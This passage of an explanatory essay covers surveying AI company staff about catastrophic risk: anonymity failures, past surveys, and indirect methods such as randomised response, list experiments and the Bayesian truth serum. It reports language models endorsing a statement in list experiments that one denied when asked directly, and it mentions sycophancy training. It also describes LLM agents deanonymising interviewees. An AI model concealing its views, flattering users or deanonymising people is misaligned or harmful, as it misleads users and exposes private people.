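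| Personal device and private network | Monitoring by the employer | The employer may see an invitation sent to a work account |

The advice to use a personal device is sensible, because a survey organiser's promises cannot protect answers that an employer records as employees type them. *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (Michelle, 2026) reports that Meta, one of the six companies, told its US staff that spring that software on their work computers would record clicks and keystrokes.

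AIWI contradicts itself about whether it collects metadata (data about how and when someone used the survey, as opposed to her answers). It advertises "no metadata collection", but when explaining how it detects impostors, it says, "We monitor metadata on survey completion". It may mean that it records how long people take and how they move between pages, but not their network addresses. Timing data doesn't identify anyone by itself. But if an employer's network log showed one employee opening the survey at 2.03 p.m. and AIWI had recorded a response starting then, the two records together could identify the response as hers. AIWI could remove the contradiction by listing what data it records and when it deletes them.

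Some of AIWI's advice on email aliases for people who book an interview is also weak. It suggests adding "+survey" to a Google or Proton username, but anyone who sees the address can still read the original username. It also suggests Apple's Hide My Email, which does conceal the user's address by generating a random one.

AIWI has a stake in the findings. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes AIWI's public and private lobbying campaign to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI tells respondents that it doesn't compare or rank companies, so their answers can't help or hurt their employer. But as part of the campaign, AIWI rates companies on the transparency of their whistleblowing systems. The ratings concern what companies publish, so AIWI's assurance may still be true, but a respondent who knows about the ratings might answer with them in mind.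 Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey, which should reassure respondents about how AIWI will treat them but doesn't make AIWI a neutral sponsor.

AIWI says it will publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet. The results should show what staff think stops them from speaking, but probably not how dangerous they think AI is, because AIWI's list of topics doesn't include the probability of a catastrophe.

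### How ordinary details identify someone

A survey can identify people without recording a name or network address. Suppose a laboratory has 400 employees, 24 of them on its safety team, and an anonymous survey asks for team, seniority and years of service. The table counts the safety team's members by seniority and years of service.

| Seniority | Under 2 years | 2 to 4 years | 5 years or more | Total |
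|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Senior | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Manager | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Only one of the 400 employees is a senior member of the safety team with at least five years' service. Anyone with a staff list can identify her and read the rest of her answers. The same is true of each of the three managers.

The organisers could drop the question about years of service and publish results only for groups of at least ten. In a July 2026 poll about layoffs, Blind, an anonymous app for professionals, left companies with fewer than ten responses out of its company-level results, according to Mint's *More than half of India's AI workers expect layoffs soon*. Blind may have done this for reliability rather than privacy.

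A minimum group size for reporting results can fail to protect anonymity if the organisers also publish totals. Suppose everyone on the safety team responds, and 15 of the 24 call the next launch reckless. The organisers report this total, along with 6 of the 11 junior staff and 6 of the 10 senior staff, but withhold the managers' results because there are only three of them. A reader can subtract 12 from 15 and learn that all the managers called the launch reckless. To prevent this, the organisers could combine managers with senior staff and report 9 out of 13.

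Written comments are harder to keep anonymous. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used AI systems with web search to look for the work the scientists had described. Of the 24 interviews that mentioned a publication, Li matched six to specific works. Some were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

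*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) also reports six confirmed matches from these interviews, though they may not be the same six. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes another attack on the interviews, but its success rate is less certain because the researchers had no list of true identities and had to judge each match by hand.

Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had removed details as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for interviews with the general workforce included an assurance that nothing participants said would be "personally attributed" to them, so some may have expected more protection than they got.

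Li had only public information. An AI company also has internal documents and messages, so it might more easily recognise an employee who describes a test result or an argument in a meeting. Organisers can reduce this danger by sorting comments into broad categories and withholding the originals. But then readers can't see the reasons behind the answers, which might have helped them tell sincere disagreement from caution.

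### What staff surveys have found

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, avoided much of the verification problem by choosing whom to invite. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to take a survey in April and May 2023, and 51 responded. Of these, 25 (49 per cent) worked at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Respondents gave their names in one questionnaire and their opinions in another, and the team withheld written comments and demographic data.

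Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey rated 50 statements about what AI companies should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Company staff were the most supportive, with an average of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 among academics. This is some evidence that company staff weren't shielding their employers from demands for more caution. Schuett and colleagues called the difference statistically significant, but their test treated every rating as independent. One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so dozens of ratings from each of 25 people provide less evidence than the same number of independent ratings would.

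Company staff were less supportive of some measures that could delay or constrain their employers. Their average score for pausing development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities was 1.4, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. For notifying a government before deploying a powerful model, their average was 0.5, compared with 1.5 for academics. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the differences are real, they may reflect sincere doubts about whether such measures would work, since nobody could be punished for an anonymous answer.

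Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement, because people can support a "risk assessment" while disagreeing about what it should involve. They also chose experts known for work on AI safety and governance, so the 25 don't represent the engineers who build the models. The researchers didn't ask how likely a catastrophe was.

*New Survey*, a summary of the results by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, lists the 33 respondents who agreed to be named. Eleven are from Google DeepMind, one is from Anthropic and none is from OpenAI. Thus 12 of the 25 company respondents (48 per cent) agreed to be named, compared with 21 of the other 26 (81 per cent). The comparison is rough because respondents could tick more than one sector. Company staff may also have needed permission to appear on the list.

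Even that list reveals a little about its members' answers. No respondent disagreed that companies should assess risks before deploying powerful models, so we know that none of the 33 people listed did. That disclosure is harmless, but if every respondent from one company called its leaders reckless, publishing the result would expose all of them.

Conjecture, Leahy and Alfour's company, surveyed its staff about extinction in April 2023 and received 23 responses. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction was 70 per cent from AI getting out of control and 80 per cent from AI in general, including misuse. AI Impacts' much larger survey of published researchers later that year found medians of 5 to 10 per cent for extinction or similar disempowerment.

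The gap is probably due in large part to who works at Conjecture. Its founders expected powerful AI soon and set it up to work on alignment, so it attracted people who already thought the danger was high. Staff may also have raised their estimates to match their leaders', but the survey can't show this without comparing answers given under different conditions. One reader of the results remarked that similar figures from Facebook's AI staff would be much stronger evidence. Those employees would be less likely to have joined because of such fears, and would have more reason to play them down.

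Published polls that ask staff of the largest AI companies for their p(doom) are hard to find, but there are more general accounts of their mood. In *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, Perrigo (2024) quoted a co-author of a government-commissioned report who said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". The quote gives an informed impression, but not the share of staff who were concerned or how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

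### The claim that 82 per cent stayed silent

In October 2026 Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, announced that 82 per cent of surveyed AI workers had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) adds that 54 per cent had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent mentioned fear of losing equity or vesting.

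It isn't clear how many people Movchan surveyed, how it found them or whether it checked where they worked. Even a large sample would mean little if the agency had recruited people through a post about dishonest employers. "AI workers" could also mean anyone from a researcher at a frontier company to a programmer adding a chatbot to a shopping site. A marketing agency benefits from the press coverage a striking percentage attracts, which is a reason to ask for its methods before relying on the number.

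The reasons respondents gave are plausible, but the survey suggests at most that some people who say they work in AI remember keeping a concern to themselves because they feared the consequences.

Even if the survey were perfect, this figure would be little evidence of how often workers keep quiet about their concerns. The same is true of the figure for students who had at some point pretended to hold more progressive views. Suppose every worker has had 17 concerns worth raising in a meeting and each time had a 10 per cent chance of keeping quiet. Then 83 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁷) would have stayed silent at least once, and 52 per cent more than once. Both figures are close to Movchan's, though these workers speak up nine times out of ten. A workforce in which 82 per cent of people had concerns and almost never voiced them could produce similar results.

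The question also combines very different concerns. An employee who noticed that a sales demonstration overstated a model's accuracy but said nothing counts among the 82 per cent, even if she thinks AI poses no danger to humanity. So does one who kept quiet in the meeting but emailed her manager afterwards. Movchan's question would also fail to count some employees who falsify their beliefs about catastrophe. An employee who privately puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent but tells reporters it is 2 per cent might never have held back in a meeting, because her meetings are about software bugs.

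Mousicos also reports that 72 per cent of respondents would support a pause in advancing AI's capabilities. That is far more than the 34 per cent of researchers who preferred slower progress in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. Opinion may have shifted after the attack on Hugging Face, company staff may differ from published researchers, or Movchan may have reached unusually worried people. Finding out which would require asking a verified sample of staff the same question.

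## Questions that conceal each person's answer

Indirect questioning covers survey designs that estimate how common a view is in a group without revealing whether any one member holds it. With such a design, organisers could verify every respondent's employment at less risk to respondents, because a leaked file of names and answers would reveal little about each person's view. These designs add noise to each answer, so their estimates are much less precise than those from direct questions.

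### Randomised response

Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed letting chance decide which question a person answers. In one version, the respondent privately uses a coin, die or spinner to select either a sensitive statement, with probability p, or its opposite. She then says whether the selected statement is true of her. The interviewer hears "yes" or "no" without knowing which statement she was answering.

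Suppose a share π of the group holds the sensitive view. A "yes" can come from someone who holds it and got the sensitive statement, or from someone who doesn't hold it and got the opposite. The expected share of "yes" answers, λ, is therefore

λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p),

which rearranges to

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1).

If p is 0.75 and 45 per cent of people say "yes", the estimated share is (0.45 + 0.75 − 1) / (1.5 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.50, or 40 per cent.

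The standard error, which measures the typical size of chance error, is √(λ(1 − λ)/n) / (2p − 1) for n respondents. With 400 respondents it is about 5 percentage points, compared with about 2.4 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. Matching the direct question's precision would take about four times as many people.

A single answer still reveals something. The table shows what an employer could infer from one employee's answer if he knew that 40 per cent of staff held the view.

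| p | Chance she holds the view if she says "yes" | Chance if she says "no" | Standard error with 400 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50% | 31% | 12.5 points |
| 0.75 | 67% | 18% | 5.0 points |
| 0.90 | 86% | 7% | 3.1 points |
| 1 (direct question) | 100% | 0% | 2.4 points |

If p were exactly one half, her answer would reveal nothing about her, and the survey would reveal nothing about the group.

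The loss of precision is worthwhile only if enough people would lie when asked directly. Warner worked through a case with 1,000 respondents, 60 per cent of whom belong to the sensitive group. If a tenth of that group deny it when asked directly, the direct estimate is 6 percentage points too low on average. Randomised response with p at 0.7 then has less than half the direct question's mean squared error, a measure that combines bias and chance error. With p at 0.6, it does worse. Warner assumed that everyone tells the truth once the spinner protects them, and he said that only experience could show whether they do.

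### List experiments

Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the list experiment in her 1984 dissertation. The organisers randomly divide respondents into two groups. Respondents in one group see several harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. Those in the other group do the same with a list that also includes the sensitive statement. Random assignment should make the groups agree with the harmless statements equally often on average, so the difference between their mean counts estimates the share of respondents who agree with the sensitive one.

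If the two groups' mean counts are 1.90 and 2.25, the estimate is 35 per cent. If each group has 200 people and the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.10, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 55 per cent. A direct question to the same 400 people would give an interval of about 30 to 40 per cent if they all answered honestly.

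A list experiment loses so much precision because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement, and the harmless statements add noise to the answers. According to *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020), a typical list experiment has about 14 times the variance of a direct question. It would need 28,000 respondents to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000.

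The estimate is also valid only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they respond to the others. The list doesn't protect someone who agrees with every statement, because a count of five out of five reveals her opinion on all five. Organisers can make this rarer by including one statement that almost everyone accepts and one that almost everyone rejects. They can also include pairs of statements that few people would accept together, so that the number of harmless statements people accept varies less. But if nearly everyone accepts exactly two of the harmless statements, an answer of three reveals that the respondent agrees with the extra one.

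Miller also proposed a way to recover some precision. Everyone answers two lists, and each group sees the sensitive statement on a different list. This roughly halves the variance of the estimate.

### The crosswise model

The crosswise model replaces the coin with a harmless fact whose frequency the organisers know. The respondent sees a sensitive statement and another such as "My mother was born in January, February or March", which is true of about a quarter of people. She says whether the two statements have the same answer (both true or both false) or different answers. Warner's formula applies again, where λ is the share who say "same" and p is 0.25. If 55 per cent say "same", the estimate is (0.55 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.5 − 1), or 40 per cent. The respondent never says "yes" to anything sensitive, though anyone who knows her mother's birthday can work out her answer.

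### A test against a real vote

Researchers rarely know how many people hold an embarrassing view, so they often assume that a survey method is more accurate if it finds more of them. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, avoided this assumption by checking methods against an election result. In 2011 Mississippi voted on a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found 44 per cent of likely voters opposed, but 57.6 per cent voted against it. Many people were apparently unwilling to tell a pollster that they opposed the amendment.

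Rosenfeld and colleagues telephoned 2,655 people officially recorded as having voted, in 19 counties where 65.3 per cent had voted "no" on the amendment. They compared a direct question with three indirect methods. One was an endorsement experiment, which asked people to rate the state's governor but first told a random half that he had campaigned for the amendment. A lower rating from that half suggested opposition to the amendment.

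| Method | Didn't answer | Average error in the estimated "no" vote |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 19% | 23.6 points too low |
| List experiment | 2% | 14.9 points too low |
| Endorsement experiment | under 1% | 6.9 points too high |
| Randomised response | 13% | 4.0 points too high |

The randomised response question used a simpler design than Warner's. Respondents tossed a coin and said "yes" if it landed heads or if they had voted for the amendment. Of those who answered, 68.5 per cent said "yes". The coin alone should have produced 50 points of this, so the other 18.5 points came from the half who tossed tails. That puts support at 18.5 / 50 = 37 per cent and opposition at 63 per cent, close to the official figure. (The errors in the table come from weighted estimates for each county, so they differ slightly.)

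This is impressive, but privacy may not fully explain it. Under these rules, only someone who tossed tails and hadn't voted for the amendment should say "no". A "no" therefore revealed that the person hadn't voted for it, which was the very thing some people wanted to hide.

Some respondents also seem not to have followed the instructions. In a practice question, "yes" was correct for everyone because they had all voted, yet about 8 per cent said "no". When asked how the practice coin had landed, 65 per cent of those who replied said heads. Rosenfeld and colleagues recalculated the "no" vote on the assumption that some people had said "heads" without tossing a coin, and got 54.9 per cent, which is 10 points too low but still closer than the direct question's estimate.

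The list experiment failed a statistical test of its assumptions, which may help explain its larger error. The setting also favoured indirect methods, because the researchers chose counties where they expected many people to hide their votes.

### False positives

A method can get a group's total right while misclassifying many individuals. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested for this in an online experiment with 6,505 participants, who played dice games in which they could cheat. They then compared each person's answers about cheating with what that person had done. Two forms of randomised response, including the kind used in Mississippi, did not reduce misreporting compared with a direct question.

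The crosswise model has a different weakness. *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?* cites Höglinger and Jann's study as evidence that the model sometimes produces false positives, attributing the sensitive trait to people who don't have it. The article also describes a study in which Höglinger and Diekmann asked people whether they had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Almost nobody in the sample should have said yes to either. Direct questions gave estimates near zero, but the crosswise model gave 8 per cent for donated organs and 5 per cent for Chagas disease.

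Careless answers could produce such errors. If the true share is π and a share r of respondents choose "same" or "different" at random, the estimate becomes (1 − r)π + r/2, which pulls every result towards 50 per cent. If the true share is zero and 16 per cent of respondents answer at random, the estimate is 8 per cent. Suppose 10 per cent of an AI company's staff want to halt development and a fifth of respondents answer at random. The crosswise estimate would be 18 per cent, which could make hidden opposition appear nearly twice as common as it is.

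Researchers disagree about how much of the crosswise model's apparent success comes from random answers. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, designed a study to separate real success from the effect of random answers, and defended the model's validity. Organisers can check for random answers by adding a question whose true answer they know, like the one about donated organs.

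### How much people usually hide

Blair and colleagues collected 264 list experiments on subjects that researchers expected people to misreport, and compared each with a direct question. People overstated their support for authoritarian governments by 14.2 points on average and understated vote buying by 8.4 points. For prejudice based on race, religion or sexual orientation, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Across all the subjects researchers expected people to underreport, the average underreporting was only 3.5 points, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*.

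These averages may be too low. In Mississippi, the direct question was off by 23.6 points and the list experiment by 14.9, so comparing the two would have suggested a bias of 8.7 points, little more than a third of the real one. Blair and colleagues also acknowledge that list experiments are too imprecise to rule out moderate biases, and that their search may have missed unpublished studies.

"When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias" argues that this bias arises only if a respondent has an audience in mind, thinks it could learn or guess her answer, believes it prefers a particular answer, and expects to suffer for giving another. The audience can be an employer. An AI researcher who fears losing her shares is in some ways more like a citizen afraid of the authorities than like someone embarrassed by a prejudice, though she has much less to fear than the citizen. If she trusts an outside survey's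 promise of anonymity, she doesn't expect her employer to learn her answer, so a question designed to conceal it adds little.

### An item for AI company staff

AI Impacts, University College London and the Centre for the Governance of AI all asked AI experts directly, so their surveys provide no indirect estimates for comparison. The following randomised response item would provide one. It uses AI Impacts' description of the catastrophe and sets p to 0.75 with two coins.

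> Toss two coins where nobody else can see them. If at least one lands heads, say whether statement A is true of you. If both land tails, say whether statement B is true of you. Answer only "true" or "false".
>
> A. I think there is at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species.
>
> B. I do not think the chance is that high.

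Real coins are better than a random number on the screen, because a respondent who distrusts the organisers may suspect that their software records the number. A practice question would help too.

The item measures how many people put their p(doom) at 10 per cent or higher, not the average p(doom). Warner noted that organisers could estimate the whole distribution by asking a separate question about each range, but each additional answer would reveal more about the respondent.

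The main obstacle is the number of staff. The table gives the 95 per cent margin of error for a random sample of a large workforce in which 40 per cent hold the view. The figures for the list experiment assume two equal groups and a standard deviation of 1.

| People who answer | Direct question, if honest | Randomised response | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±19 points | ±39 points | ±78 points |
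| 100 | ±10 | ±20 | ±39 |
| 400 | ±5 | ±10 | ±20 |
| 1,580 | ±2 | ±5 | ±10 |

The Centre for the Governance of AI's 2023 survey had 25 company respondents, too few for any of these methods. Surveying everyone in a small group doesn't solve the problem. If all 24 members of a safety team answered honestly, a direct question would give an exact result, but the two-coin item would still have a margin of error of about 35 points because the coins add noise.

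Blair and colleagues calculated how biased answers to a direct question must be before a list experiment gives a more accurate estimate. The corrected thresholds are 3.9 percentage points with 2,000 respondents and 5.6 with 1,000. The same calculation gives about 9 points with 400 respondents and 18 with 100. A list experiment in one laboratory would therefore be worthwhile only if its staff hid their views much more than people do on most of the subjects studied. The two-coin item is more precise and needs a bias of only about 4 points with 400 respondents.

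A survey needs more people to show that staff are hiding anything. Suppose organisers ask half the sample directly and give the other half the two-coin item. With 400 people, the two results would have to differ by about 22 points for the survey to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. With 1,580 people, as in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, about 11 points would be enough. The method therefore suits surveys of the whole field better than surveys of a single company, but field-wide surveys reach fewer of the people with the most to lose by speaking.

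Indirect questions also don't stop respondents from trying to skew the result. If 20 of the 400 respondents answer "true" whatever their coins show, to make the staff look worried, they raise the estimate by about 5.5 points, because the formula that removes the coins' effect also magnifies false answers. The same 20 people could raise the result of a direct question by only about 3 points.

Opposite falsehoods can also cancel out. If 10 of 100 employees hide their worry to please their managers and 10 others feign it to please their friends in AI safety, a direct question and a perfect indirect one would give the same result. Organisers could compare the two methods separately among safety and product staff, but this would divide a sample that is already too small.

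Researchers can query language models as often as they like, so sample size is hardly a problem. Chupilkin (2026), in *Hidden Topics*, ran list experiments on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, collecting 100 answers from each model for each version of the list. Adding the statement that mass surveillance can sometimes be justified raised the average count for all three models, although Anthropic's never endorsed it when he asked directly. These results are not evidence of what the companies' employees believe, but one of his precautions would also be useful in a survey of people. He added an obviously false statement, that the Sun rises in the West, and confirmed that a longer list did not raise the count by itself.

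## Rewarding honest answers that cannot be checked

Indirect questions make honesty safer, but they don't give anyone a reason to be honest. Payment might provide one. When the answer to a question will eventually be known, organisers can use a proper scoring rule, a payment formula that gives forecasters the highest expected reward for reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, if a forecaster reports a probability q, they could pay her 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − q² dollars if it doesn't. If she thinks the chance is 20 per cent, she can expect to earn the most by reporting 20 per cent.

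### Why nobody can collect on extinction

This formula fails for extinction because she can't spend the money if it happens. Only the payment for survival matters to her, and its expected value is 0.8 × (1 − q²). An honest report of 20 per cent earns her about 77 cents on average, but a report of zero earns 80 cents. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, makes the same point about bankruptcy. A forecaster who gets paid at the end of the quarter only if the company still exists earns the most on average by reporting no risk of failure.

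Even if humanity survives, delayed payment is a problem. At 5 per cent interest, $1,000 promised in a hundred years is worth less than $8 today, and most of today's experts won't be alive to collect it.

Someone could instead pay the worried researcher now and have her repay more later if humanity survives. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of extinction within ten years. Ignoring interest, she should accept $100 today in return for repaying up to $125 in ten years. But that is a loan at about 2.3 per cent a year, which a researcher with no fear of AI would probably accept too.

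### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which scores people's answers against other people's answers instead of the facts. Each respondent picks an answer, then predicts what share of respondents will pick each option. Her answer earns

log(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions (the nth root of the product of n predictions). An answer scores above zero if it is more common than people predicted.

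Suppose researchers have to call the risk from AI "high" or "not high". Everyone predicts that 15 per cent will say "high", but 30 per cent do. An answer of "high" then scores ln(0.30/0.15) = ln 2 = 0.69, and "not high" scores ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19.

Respondents also receive a score for their predictions. For each option, the organisers multiply the actual share by log(predicted share / actual share), then add up the results. A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other scores less. In this example, everyone loses 0.07 for predicting 15 per cent. If the two scores have equal weight, those who said "high" score 0.62 in total and the rest score −0.27. The combined gains of the 30 per cent who said "high" equal the combined losses of the other 70 per cent, so all the scores add up to zero.

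### Why honesty can pay

The method relies on the fact that holding a view is evidence that other people hold it too. Suppose researchers think their field is equally likely to be worried or calm, where 40 per cent of a worried field and 10 per cent of a calm one privately consider the risk high. A researcher who considers the risk high should put the chance that the field is worried at 80 per cent, because her opinion is four times as common in a worried field as in a calm one. She predicts that 34 per cent will say "high" (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10). A colleague who doesn't consider the risk high puts the chance of a worried field at 40 per cent and predicts that 22 per cent will say "high".

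The group's average prediction includes the lower guesses of unworried people, so she expects her view to be more common than the group predicts. The table gives the score for each answer if everyone else is honest.

| Answer | Score if the field is worried | Score if it is calm | What a worried researcher expects | What an unworried researcher expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0.42 | −0.83 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
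| "Not high" | −0.20 | 0.16 | −0.12 | 0.02 |

Both researchers expect to earn more by telling the truth. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody expects to gain by lying as long as everyone else is honest.

### What breaks when the assumptions fail

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists the assumptions behind Prelec's result. The group must be large, and its members must start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. Those beliefs must treat all respondents alike. Respondents' opinions must also be independent of one another once the overall state of the field is fixed.

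In a small group, one answer can change the result. If everyone in a group of ten predicts that 5 per cent will tick "high" and one person ticks it by mistake, the share rises to 10 per cent and she scores 0.69, though nobody agrees with her. Lehmann describes later versions that work with two or three people, but these tend to be more complicated or limited to yes-or-no answers.

The assumption of shared starting beliefs is most likely to fail among people who feel isolated. Suppose a worried researcher thinks only 5 per cent of her colleagues agree with her, but that news coverage has led them to predict 20 per cent. She expects to score ln(0.05/0.20) = −1.39 for telling the truth and ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.17 for lying. If many colleagues in fact share her worry, honesty would have scored higher, but she has to answer before she finds out. The truth serum could therefore fail under pluralistic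 ignorance, when hidden opinion is most worth uncovering. According to Lehmann, survey data show that people often start from very different beliefs.

Independence fails if colleagues form their opinions together. A researcher who settled her views in discussion with her safety team has learned something about the team's opinions but little about those of the company's engineers.

Respondents can also collude. Suppose 20 people out of 100 agree to say "high" and to predict that only 1 per cent will say it, while the other 80 say "not high" and correctly predict that 20 per cent will say "high". The false predictions lower the geometric mean of all predictions to 11 per cent, so each "high" answer scores ln(0.20/0.11), or 0.60. They also reduce each colluder's prediction score by 0.43. If answers and predictions are weighted equally, each colluder still gains 0.17, which comes out of the scores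 of the honest 80.

### Psychologists and questionable research

The best-known use of the truth serum is a survey that Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec published in 2012. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities and asked them to say anonymously whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. Of these, 2,155 (36 per cent) responded, though a third of those who began the survey didn't finish it.

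The researchers told one group only that they would donate to charity on each respondent's behalf. They told the other group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful the answers were, as judged by an algorithm published in *Science*, and gave a link to the article. The money went to charity because the researchers couldn't pay individuals according to their scores in an anonymous survey.

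| Practice | Admitted it, ordinary group (per cent) | Admitted it, truth serum group (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6 | 22.5 |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27.0 | 35.0 |
| Reporting only studies that "worked" | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Leaving out some of a study's conditions | 27.7 | 27.4 |

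Across the nine practices other than falsifying data, the average admission rate rose from 33.0 to 36.6 per cent. Only the increases for stopping early and for claiming a prediction were statistically significant after correction for testing ten practices. The rate for falsifying data nearly tripled, but so few people admitted it that the increase could be due to chance. Admissions tended to rise most for the practices that respondents found hardest to defend, as we would expect if people were hiding those most.

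John and colleagues also asked what share of psychologists who had engaged in each practice would admit it. If 20 per cent admit a practice and respondents expect only 40 per cent of those who did it to admit it, the true rate would be 0.20 / 0.40, or 50 per cent. A survey of AI company staff could estimate hidden worry this way. But Lehmann objects that the truth serum rewards honesty only when people expect others to be honest, and asking this question means assuming that many won't be.

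### The formula or the instruction?

John and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the payment from that of the request to be truthful. Most later studies have the same weakness, because organisers rarely explain the formula and instead tell respondents that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that the claim may be false, since it holds only if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions are met.

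The instruction can have a large effect. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, people who had to give up the money donated 44 per cent of their earnings, while people asked what they would donate said 77 per cent. A third group, asked the same hypothetical question but told that honesty would earn the most, said 47 per cent. There is also a little evidence that the scores themselves encourage honesty. In an experiment with 27 participants, people who saw their scores but received no instruction about honesty claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on.

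More recent tests are discouraging. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to replicate an earlier finding that the method changed answers to philosophical questions, such as whether torture is ever permissible. They found no significant difference between answers given under the truth serum and answers given for a fee alone. They did find weak evidence that predicting other people's answers changes one's own, even with no reward for honesty.

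Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, randomly assigned 877 people to a regular payment or one of two versions of the truth serum. They expected the truth serum to make people agree more often with socially undesirable statements, but people agreed less often. Paying part of the bonus halfway through, to show that it was real, made no significant difference. The full bonus was only £1, so larger sums might work better.

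Both the 2012 survey and Neville and Williams's experiment rely on the assumption that more admissions mean more honesty. This is reasonable for research misconduct, since few people would falsely confess to it, but not for p(doom), which people may have reasons to overstate or understate. If a truth serum raised the average estimate from 10 to 15 per cent, we couldn't tell from the change alone which figure was closer to private opinion.

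### Peer prediction and bets on other people's answers

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, asks each person only for her own answer. The organisers use that answer to calculate how likely another, randomly chosen respondent is to give each possible answer, then pay her according to how well this forecast matches what that respondent says. The method works with as few as three people, but the organisers have to know respondents' starting beliefs and how a respondent's own opinion changes those beliefs.

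Respondents can also game peer prediction. In an online experiment by Gao and colleagues, described by Lehmann, people played a simple peer prediction game repeatedly and soon coordinated on false answers that paid more. People who received a fixed fee were more truthful. Cheating was unusually easy in this game because players could learn over many rounds and see what each combination of answers would earn.

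A Bayesian market turns the same idea into a bet. In Lehmann's example, an asset pays $1 multiplied by the share of respondents who buy it. At a price of 35 cents, a respondent should buy if she expects more than 35 per cent of the others to buy. The organisers set the price so that only people who would answer "yes" to a question have reason to expect that many buyers. One possible question Lehmann mentions is whether the chance of a major AI crisis this century is at least a given percentage. Measuring a whole range of probabilities could take a hundred such questions, which would exhaust respondents.

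Baillon and colleagues tested a similar method, peer betting, and explained the rewards in full. In one study, participants could do extra work to gather evidence before guessing which of two boxes was the right one. Those rewarded through peer betting did more of this work than those with no incentive, but less than those who could win money for guessing correctly. A similar reward might encourage AI researchers who have never thought about extinction to do so before answering. In the other study, peer betting led more people to admit breaking safety guidance on infectious disease.

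### Surprisingly popular answers

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same two questions to look for the correct answer rather than to reward honesty. They choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people reject it.

Most people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, so the rule selects it. Across 490 questions on subjects including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. Lehmann reports that several later studies found little or no advantage over simpler methods.

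In the example where 30 per cent of researchers say "high" and everyone predicted 15 per cent, the rule would select "high". This would be evidence of danger if the 30 per cent knew something the others didn't, as people who have heard of Harrisburg do. But worried researchers may just have kept quiet, leading their colleagues to underestimate how many of them there were. "High" would then be surprisingly popular whether or not the risk was high.

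In the 2022 survey of language researchers, the average guess about colleagues' views on catastrophe was almost exactly right, so neither answer would have been surprisingly popular.

### Paying AI researchers

Published AI risk surveys that pay experts using the Bayesian truth serum are hard to find. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses Prelec's score to train language models not to tell users what they want to hear. It scores responses in groups of 64 and keeps predictions slightly above zero. Surveys of people would need a similar precaution, because a single prediction of 0 per cent makes the geometric mean of the predictions zero and the score for that answer infinite.

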